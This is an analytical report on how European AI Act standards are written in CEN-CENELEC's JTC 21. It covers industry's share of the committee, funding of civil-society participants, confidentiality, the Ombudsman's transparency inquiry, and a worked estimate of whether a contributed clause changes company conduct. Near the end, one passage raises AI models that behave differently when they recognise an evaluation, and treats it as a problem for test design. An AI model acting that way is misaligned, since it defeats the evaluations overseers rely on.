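Committee members who submit text and answer objections usually get nothing from the committee for this work. CEN and CENELEC don't employ the experts who write their standards, and the experts typically cover their own travel and hotels, according to *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory. The investigation draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards work, several of them anonymous. Their accounts contain useful detail but may be more negative than average, because Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and chose which remarks to print.

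Whether the work is thankless depends on who does it. An employee of a large technology company is paid a salary to do it, and the employer may get a standard it can easily follow. The company can also take public credit, as when an Oracle executive wrote on LinkedIn that the company was "proud to be at the forefront" of AI standardisation. The work is much more thankless for a researcher or a small charity, though not in every respect.

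### Time, fees and travel

In the investigation, Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, the European consumer organisation, calls fee-based membership of national standards bodies "a business-oriented model". A multinational can easily afford the fee in every country where it has an office.

Time is a bigger burden than money for almost everybody. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says that consolidating all the feedback while taking an active part in meetings is a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents, then sat with people who had twenty years' experience and knew the rules by heart.

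In addition to drafting, participants attend plenary meetings. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes a four-day meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. The next lasted three days, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), but it was online, so participants had no hotel costs.

Newcomers may also struggle to find anyone to ask about taking part. HLF Workstream 3's *Annexes survey results* (2024), from a group that reviewed national standards bodies, asked EU governments whether they had an office or contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part in national standardisation. Eight of the 14 that replied had none. Appointing a contact person is probably one of the cheapest improvements available, although it wouldn't make meetings any shorter.

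A charity that wants to influence a standard early may have to join both the European committee, JTC 21, and its international counterpart. When Corporate Europe Observatory checked JTC 21's published work programme, more than a third of the standards in development closely resembled ISO/IEC standards. The four stakeholder organisations that the EU funds have a place in JTC 21 but no automatic place in the international committee, and Dornier says that joining both would double the resources they need. Organisations that have the resources for only the European meetings often start with a text that others have already written.

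### What the grants show

The European Commission reports the average yearly EU grants to these four organisations. The figures cover all their standards work, from toys to building materials, and the Commission doesn't give a separate figure for AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
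| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The size of an organisation's grant is a poor guide to how much it does in JTC 21. ECOS receives more than twice as much as ETUC but is much less active there. Assuming an employee costs €90,000 a year, ETUC's grant pays for about four people, who have to follow every kind of standard that affects workers.

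The Commission's own evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets what the four organisations spend on standardisation. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the funding often insufficient. Both can be right, because a grant may cover the meetings an organisation attends but not all those it would need to attend to keep up with Microsoft.

Nobody has published what the large companies spend. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei in JTC 21, and two from Amazon. If Microsoft's four each spent half their time on the committee, their work would cost about half of ETUC's yearly grant at the same assumed salary, and more at the salaries Microsoft probably pays. The actual cost could be lower, because some of them may only read the committee's emails.

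None of the EU money in the table is meant for an independent AI safety organisation. The AI Standards Lab has relied on philanthropy instead, including a $200,000 grant, and planned to pay its analysts by the hour. At an assumed $50 an hour, the grant would buy 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work. This is enough to write a catalogue of risks, but EN 18286 alone took more than three years from the first request to publication. The grant is evidence that at least one funder thought the work worth paying for, but not of how much of the resulting text reached a standard.

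### Secrecy and credit

A European standard names the committee that prepared it but not the people who wrote it. An expert who spends two years getting a clause on missed urgent messages into a standard can't easily prove that the clause was theirs, since the drafts and minutes are confidential.

The confidentiality rules are a little less strict than many participants seem to think. CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations state that working documents "should not be made available" outside the bodies that cooperate in the work. Under a separate code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of each meeting, participants promise to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" when they use information that isn't in the official minutes, unless they have prior consent. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the promise without these limits, which appear in the European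 Commission's quotation of the same sentence.

Experts can therefore say that they belong to JTC 21, and many do so on LinkedIn. But the confidentiality rules can discourage people from sharing even what they are allowed to share. One non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad that "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee". Company employees lose little by staying quiet, but academics need publications and may have to explain to a hiring committee what came of several hundred hours of meetings.

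The copyright rules generally let contributors keep using their own text, so they have some room to publish. A researcher could probably publish a paper on how to test triage systems with new messages. An account of how the working group changed the proposal would be harder to publish, because it would reveal the contents of drafts and what other people said.

Publishing work before offering it to a standards body largely solves the problem of credit. The AI Standards Lab's catalogue has six named authors, who can put it on their CVs whatever JTC 21 does with the entries. They gave up the right to be credited when somebody copies an entry, but a standard wouldn't have credited them anyway.

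A committee expert's contribution is less secure than a published paper, because colleagues can delete it after the expert has left. Some people don't much mind this. The few civil society and independent experts in JTC 21 are very active in its working groups, and told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. They have an obvious reason to believe this, but their account suggests that the work can be satisfying without public recognition.

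### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory found 143 people who seemed to be involved in JTC 21. It classed 54 as representing companies and 24 as representing consultancies, which together made up 55%. It classed another 23 as coming from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The European Commission reports that in the committee's own questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

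| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published in January 2025 | Launched on 14 March 2025 |
| Who counted | An outside campaign group | The committee's own task group on inclusiveness |
| Method | Searches of LinkedIn and other public sources | Questions to experts about themselves |
| Coverage | 143 people, when the Commission put the total above 200 | Working groups; the Commission gives no number of replies |
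| Consultants | Separate category, then added to companies | The Commission gives no separate figure |

Neither method is very good. Corporate Europe Observatory couldn't confirm every person's membership, and it missed people who don't mention the committee online. It sees no reason to suspect a bias, but such gaps are rarely random. A consultant who hopes to sell advice on the AI Act has more reason to advertise a seat on JTC 21 than a civil servant does, while large companies might tell their staff to be discreet. The questionnaire's results depend on who answered, and members who care about inclusiveness were perhaps the keenest to respond.

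The two results may not conflict, depending on what "independent" means. Without the companies and consultancies, 65 of the 143 people in Corporate Europe Observatory's count remain. If all 65 fit the questionnaire's four categories, and seven of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, the same committee would have a narrow non-industry majority of 72.

Some consultants are independent, such as a self-employed engineer who pays their own way. Others work for Deloitte or Ernst & Young, which each had several people on the committee. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who is paying them, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies hire them as representatives in countries where the companies have no office. If this is common, counting consultants as independent understates industry's presence on the committee, although counting them all as industry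 overstates it.

The Commission has cited both accounts of the membership. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants", then a year later cited the questionnaire in its answer to the Ombudsman. The membership may have changed in between, but different definitions could also explain the discrepancy.

### Why head counts may not measure influence

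Corporate Europe Observatory's main claim is that the largest technology companies dominate the committee. The evidence for this comes from its interviews and from who holds which positions. Its count alone doesn't establish dominance, because more than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American firms, and civil society had roughly the same number.

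Most committee members do little. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company or charity with one of those five probably has more influence than one with ten silent members, which is encouraging for a small organisation that can spare one persistent person.

Employees of one company can also look like several independent participants. An expert described people from seven countries who raised their hands together, gave very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. A chair trying to judge consensus might mistake this for broad international agreement. Dornier had also seen an expert defend another country's comment, which was written by someone who worked for the same company as the expert.

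National committees matter because they decide the votes, and several have even fewer members from civil society than JTC 21 does. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 4% from civil society on France's AI committee and two people out of 89 on Britain's. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry.

Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed on, not their employer's. But one JTC 21 expert said the real influence lies in how delegates present a position, since they can support it halfheartedly or ask for clarification at a convenient moment. Questionnaires won't detect this kind of influence.

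Contributors can also gain influence by bringing prepared text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, says that a draft often begins as an empty page with an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it as the starting point for everybody else. A safety organisation with a good catalogue of clauses can do the same, even without branches in seven countries.

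The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows that industry doesn't always get its way. According to an expert who sat on both the international and European committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for the standard to serve as the AI Act's quality management system. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. But other experts objected that it didn't fit the Act, the committee agreed to go through it line by line, and the Commission eventually ruled it out. The dispute still delayed the work by over a year. Some interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay, but offered no proof.

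### The case for industry's large role

The European Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning legal duties into technical specifications takes highly technical people, many of whom work in industry, and that companies are the main users of the finished standards. A working group in which nobody had built a triage system might demand data that no hospital keeps, or a test that costs more than the product.

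This is a good argument for including companies, but a weaker one for letting them outnumber everyone else, especially on questions where engineers have no special authority, such as what rate of missed emergencies patients should accept. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards that focus on best practice over ones that set enforceable requirements. Companies have relevant knowledge about what a requirement would cost, but they also have a reason to overstate the cost.

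### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2025). It had already questioned the Commission in writing, met its staff, and asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which is responsible for the standards on risk and quality management.

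The complainant wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. These rules would make minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations public, require consultants to name their clients, and bring in more people who represent the interests of society.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, she asked the Commission 13 questions about its monitoring of the work, the confidentiality rules and the committee's make-up. She also asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. The Commission had earlier said it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it, and she found this position hard to reconcile with recent judgments.

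In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it has to monitor the process in detail, but it gave several reasons for not disclosing the documents:

- **It didn't hold them.** CEN and CENELEC keep JTC 21's documents on their own online platform. The membership list there shows which national body appointed each expert, but no employer.
- **Drafts aren't law.** The Commission applies the Court of Justice's ruling on public access only to cited standards, not to drafts or minutes.
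- **Disclosure would do commercial harm.** CEN and CENELEC sell standards, and EU law on access to documents protects their commercial interests and intellectual property unless there is an overriding public interest.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because five officials in the AI Office's compliance unit and a few others can open the JTC 21 folders, according to a footnote in the same reply. The Commission may be legally right that reading a document on somebody else's platform isn't the same as holding it. But its officials, unlike the public, can check what a working group decided.

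The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would shut out any company that provides AI systems. This is a fair objection to copying the rules whole, but not to a simpler rule under which people declare their employer or client and still take part.

In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts to include people, but that important issues remained, mainly about transparency. The Commission had read the Court's ruling to mean that there could be no overriding public interest in seeing minutes or agendas. Anjinho pointed out that the Court had ruled on finished standards and taken no position on documents from the process of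 writing them. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

The European Ombudsman announced the outcome of the complaint on 27 November 2026, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She asked the Commission to secure more transparency from the organisations that develop the standards. She addressed the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private associations outside her jurisdiction. She can't force the Commission to comply, so the complainant has official support for its argument but still has no right to read the drafts.

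The Commission's standardisation request for the AI Act already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part. The Commission could try to require them to publish affiliations in its next request, though they might refuse.

### Remedies and what they would cost

Paying independent experts is the most direct remedy. Putting a full-time expert in each of JTC 21's five working groups would cost €450,000 a year in total at the salary assumed earlier, about a tenth of what the four funded organisations receive together. But somebody would have to choose the experts, and people whose salaries depend on the Commission may hesitate to contradict it. The experts would also have no vote unless a national committee adopted their position.

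Naming contributors would cost almost no money. A list of experts at the back of each standard would give academics something to show an employer, and readers could see how many contributors worked for the same company. But people may defend a clause more stubbornly when their name is attached to it. People who only attended meetings would also get credit unless the committee recorded who wrote what, which may be impossible to establish after three years of edits.

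A public register of employers and clients seems the most worthwhile of these measures, since it would help with both the disputed head counts and the line-manager problem. The standards bodies would need to deal with data protection, which the Commission has given as one reason for not making JTC 21's minutes public. Some consultants would probably leave rather than name a client, and the committee would lose their expertise.

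Open drafts would help outsiders most, because researchers could spot a missing risk before the enquiry, but they would also be the most expensive remedy. Companies might not pay for a finished standard if a nearly identical draft was free. CEN, CENELEC and the national bodies would have to replace that income, and raising membership fees to do it would hurt the small organisations the reform was meant to help. Experts might also suggest fewer tentative ideas if competitors and journalists could read them the next day.

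JTC 21 has tried cheaper ways to make its work more open. In autumn 2024 its chair published an overview of several dozen work items, a step he called highly unusual for a standards committee. The task group on inclusiveness, which Small Business Standards and ETUC started in January 2023, produces a public newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The group also proposed improvements after the questionnaire, but according to the Commission's reply, the proposals and the results are on the members' platform. By February 2026 ETUC was linking to a page of key findings on the committee's public website.

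The Ada Lovelace Institute would take some decisions away from JTC 21. It suggests that the Commission write common specifications on safety and fundamental rights where harmonised standards fall short, and that the EU create a benchmarking institute to work on questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Public officials would be accountable for the most contested choices, and safety researchers could do this work as salaried employees. The EU would have to pay for the institute and compete for staff with the companies that already send people to JTC 21.

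## Judging whether a contribution made a difference

Anyone who pays for standards work, whether the EU or a philanthropist, will eventually want to know what it achieved. It isn't enough that an expert sat on the committee, or even that the expert's text is in a draft, because a committee can delete text and a company can ignore it. To affect safety through a standard, a contribution normally has to get through five steps:

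1. The working group accepts the text into its draft.
2. The text survives the enquiry.
3. It ends up in normative text, as a requirement that a company can fail to meet.
4. The document gains legal or commercial force, for example through citation in the Official Journal or a buyer's contract.
5. Somebody does something differently because of the text.

### What would count as evidence

Take the invented clause that makes the provider of a hospital triage system test it on 1,000 new urgent messages.

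| Step | Good evidence | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The clause appears in a working draft soon after the expert submits it, and the minutes record the decision | Committee members |
| Surviving enquiry | The clause is in the enquiry draft and the final text, and the comments show who objected to it | Participants see the comments; others can only compare the two texts |
| Normative text | The published standard has the clause as a numbered requirement with "shall" | Anyone with a copy |
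| Force | The Commission cites the standard, or hospitals demand it in tenders | Mostly public |
| Changed conduct | The provider started collecting new messages because of the clause, and similar companies outside its reach didn't | The provider, and perhaps an inspector |

Confidentiality hides most of the evidence for acceptance and for what happened at enquiry, so a funder can't catch an expert who exaggerates.

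Contributors who publish their wording before the enquiry draft appears can at least compare the two. Unusual details are the easiest to recognise. If a contributor proposed messages "dated after the training cut-off of every model in the system" and the enquiry draft requires them in those words, the source is fairly clear. A requirement that test data be independent is weaker evidence, because many people could have suggested it.

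Open procedures make success and failure easier to trace. In Britain, the requirement on system design that DSIT added at respondents' suggestion can be traced into the normative text of EN 304 223. But there's no public evidence that it has made any AI system more resistant to attacks.

Several civil society organisations wanted the EU's Code of Practice to set quantitative thresholds for acceptable risk, but they failed to get them. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) describes their position at a workshop in Brussels that April, before the drafting began. The final Code is public, and it still lets companies choose their own thresholds.

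### What happened to the AI Standards Lab's checklists

The AI Standards Lab planned to write risk checklists for JTC 21, and JTC 21 has a technical report in preparation whose title calls it a check list. It's tempting to conclude that the Lab's work led to the report, but the public record doesn't show that the two are connected. The relevant events are these:

- **March 2023:** The Lab began as a pilot project under Koen Holtman.
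- **July 2023:** A data sheet on Luxembourg's official standards website, Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed a JTC 21 project called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management".
- **December 2023:** The Lab advertised for analysts to write its checklists.
- **May 2024:** ETUC reported that the risk management standard would have an annex provisionally titled "Risk Catalogue", and that Holtman had written a style guide for people contributing to it.
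- **May 2026:** The standard went out for enquiry without an annex of that name. Annex A, about five pages long, gives examples of hazards and harms.
- **July 2026:** A newer data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed the check list as a technical report in preparation, without a number.

The Lab's plan seems connected to the annex. In its proposal for the risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC promised "check lists for AI risk management" covering risk sources, harms and countermeasures, the three topics the Lab's analysts were to write about. Holtman's guide also allowed for outside writing projects that would send text to the committee through an expert, which is how the Lab meant to work.

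But a connection with the plan for the annex doesn't show that the committee accepted any of the Lab's text. The working group had other material, including PLOT4ai, a library of AI threats designed by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá. ETUC says the group was using PLOT4ai to fill the catalogue.

The origin of the separate technical report is even harder to trace. Its title was on the list five months before the Lab's advertisement but four months after the pilot began, and neither data sheet includes the proposer's name. JTC 21 may have moved the planned annex into the report, or the two may always have been separate projects.

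Someone with the full enquiry draft could compare Annex A with the Lab's published catalogue, but even close similarities might only mean that both drew on the same research. The Lab also let anyone copy the catalogue's entries "with or without attribution", as Gipiškis and colleagues put it. This is a sensible way to get text adopted, but it makes reuse hard to detect or prove.

It is unknown whether the Lab's contributions were accepted or whether they survived the enquiry stage. As originally planned, the checklists could not have become normative text, because CEN-CENELEC's proposal described them as "an informational resource".

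The standard doesn't have legal force yet either. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish it on 30 March 2027, but the draft reached enquiry about fifteen months late, so publication could easily be delayed too.

The style guide is the best-documented contribution. ETUC credited Holtman by name and thought the writing tips might help with any other standard. If the guide taught twenty newcomers to write usable text, it could matter more than any single checklist entry, but there is no public count of how many people used it.

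### Why a technical report gives no presumption of conformity

A technical report contains information, not requirements, so a provider cannot conform to it. Even if the company behind the triage system completed every item on a checklist, an inspector could still make it prove from scratch that it complied with Article 9.

JTC 21 is preparing another technical report, which explains how its standards fit together. StandICT.eu describes the report as informative in its *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* and warns that the report "will not lead to presumption of conformity". BSI gives the same warning on its project page.

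A published checklist could still have some influence, because Article 8 of the Act requires providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account. An inspector could cite the list as evidence that a hazard was well known, much as the English Court of Appeal used the British Standard on balustrades against the Ritz. The provider could reply that the hazard didn't matter for its product. A requirement to check for the hazard would at least oblige the provider to show that it had looked.

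### Do standards change what companies do?

It is too early to measure the effects of the AI Act's standards. The closest evidence on AI companies is a comparison that Stelling, Yang and colleagues published in 2025, before the EU's Code was final. They searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for statements that matched the safety measures in the Code's third draft. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

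The result is useful mainly as a baseline. If five companies already described a measure before the Code existed, their continued use of it isn't an effect of the Code. An evaluator should look at the measures that few companies had mentioned, and at companies that had said little about any of them. The comparison is also based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did.

Signing is a poor measure of the Code's effect for a similar reason. A company that already does most of what the Code requires can sign with little extra work, so signatories would probably look safer than other companies even if the Code had changed nothing.

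Researchers have had the same difficulty with older management standards. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much more likely to survive than similar non-adopters, and surviving adopters' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

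Matching makes the two groups alike only in characteristics the researchers can observe. Ambitious managers, for example, may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to expand the business. Some of the growth could also have come from customers who insist on the certificate, even if the company itself didn't improve. For safety work, the small change in injuries is the more relevant result, though ISO 9001 isn't mainly about safety.

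The evidence on ISO 14001, which covers environmental management, is more encouraging. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the study accounted for past emissions and compliance records and tried to correct for the fact that facilities choose whether to seek certification. Such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check, but the study at least measured emissions, which are a real outcome.

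The AI Act's staggered dates could allow a better study than any of these. The duties for recruitment tools begin eight months before those for AI in medical devices. A researcher could record how both kinds of company test their systems in mid-2027 and again in mid-2028. If only the recruitment companies improved, the new duties would be a likely cause. To separate the effect of a standard from that of the Act, the researcher could check whether companies improved most where the standard is specific. Medical companies already work under strict safety rules and some will prepare early, which would weaken the comparison.

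### Paperwork and outdated practice

Critics argue that standards mostly produce paperwork. In March 2024, Pouget and Zuhdi provided good evidence for this. They found that many AI standards concentrated on governance, transparency and human control but were vague about technical matters. They cite a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that eight promising AI standards all had middling or poor maturity and detail. Under existing risk management standards, companies also had to document risks and set criteria for accepting them, but they got no meaningful guidance on how to do so, which meant a company could comply by thoroughly documenting a bad system.

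The emissions study is a partial answer, because ISO 14001 is a management standard and sets no limits on emissions. Writing procedures down may make a company notice problems it would otherwise miss. Standards can also be far more concrete. Pouget and Zuhdi describe European specifications for HIV and SARS-CoV-2 tests, which set the number of experiments, who should administer the test, what to measure and the results needed to pass. Most AI tests aren't mature enough to be specified in this much detail, so contributors may first have to help develop them.

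A standard can also hold back better practice. Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of IEC 61508-3, a 2010 standard on safety-critical software, which recommends against using AI because AI components are hard to verify. ISO and IEC had announced a specification for AI in safety functions by March 2024, but according to Portail Qualité it was still under development in July 2026. The 2010 recommendation may well have been right at the time, and may still be right for many systems, but engineers have waited a long time for advice on the exceptions.

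If the EU cites a standard that contains a weak test, the test could do more damage, because a company that replaced it with a better one would have to defend the decision. A standard sets a minimum, so companies can add a better test when it is possible to run both, but those with limited budgets will often run only the required one. Standards probably improve careless companies more than they improve the most careful ones.

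Sometimes it's better to leave a clause out. If nobody has a good test for models that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, a bad pass mark could be worse than none, because companies would use it to claim they had dealt with the problem.

### A worked estimate

All the numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose a contributor spends 400 hours on one clause. The chance of each step, given that the clause has got through the steps before it, is 0.3 for acceptance, 0.6 for surviving the enquiry, 0.5 for ending up in normative text, 0.7 for gaining force and 0.4 for changing somebody's conduct. The chance of getting through all five is:

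0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.0252, or about 2.5%

Dividing 400 hours by 0.0252 gives about 15,900 hours per expected success, or roughly eight years of full-time work. The table shows what happens if the contributor raises one chance by 0.1 and the others stay the same.

| Chance that improves | From | To | Chance of changed conduct | Hours per expected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.36% | 11,900 |
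| Surviving enquiry | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.94% | 13,600 |
| Normative text | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.02% | 13,200 |
| Force | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.88% | 13,900 |
| Changed conduct | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.15% | 12,700 |

Acceptance matters most here because it is the least likely step, so the same increase in probability makes the largest proportional difference. Contributors can also influence this step the most, by finding out what the draft lacks and talking to the working group before writing. Raising the chance of acceptance from 0.3 to 0.4 would justify up to 133 extra hours of work.

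But a contributor shouldn't weaken the clause too much to get it accepted. Suppose a vaguer version has a 50% chance of acceptance but only a 20% chance of changing conduct. The overall chance falls to 2.1%, even though the contributor's record of accepted text looks better.

The result improves a lot if one clause binds many firms. Suppose it applies to 50 firms, and each has a 40% chance of changing what it does if the clause gains force. The chance of the clause gaining force is still only 6.3%, but 20 firms on average would then change. That averages 1.26 firms per attempt, or about 320 hours per firm changed. The contributor still has a roughly 94% chance of achieving nothing, so a funder should judge a portfolio of such projects rather than a single one.

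Some of the simplifications make the work look worse than it is. A contributor can stop when a committee rejects the text. If 250 of the 400 hours go into writing the clause and the other 150 are needed only after acceptance, an attempt takes 295 hours on average and the hours per success fall to about 11,700. Rejected text may also be useful in another standard or to a company that reads it voluntarily.

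Other omissions make the work look better than it is. If there's an even chance that somebody else would have proposed an equally good clause, the contributor's effect is halved and the time required rises to about 31,700 hours. The calculation also counts any change in conduct as a success, even a trivial or harmful one.

The most important omission may be the value of blocking a bad clause. Suppose one is already in the draft and has the same chances at the remaining steps, which gives it an 8.4% chance of changing somebody's conduct for the worse. If an expert who spends 40 hours objecting has an even chance of getting it deleted, avoiding one harmful change takes about 950 hours on average, less than a sixteenth of the time needed for a good change in the original example. But the published standard would contain no trace of this work, and the expert couldn't show a funder the earlier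 draft that contained the clause.
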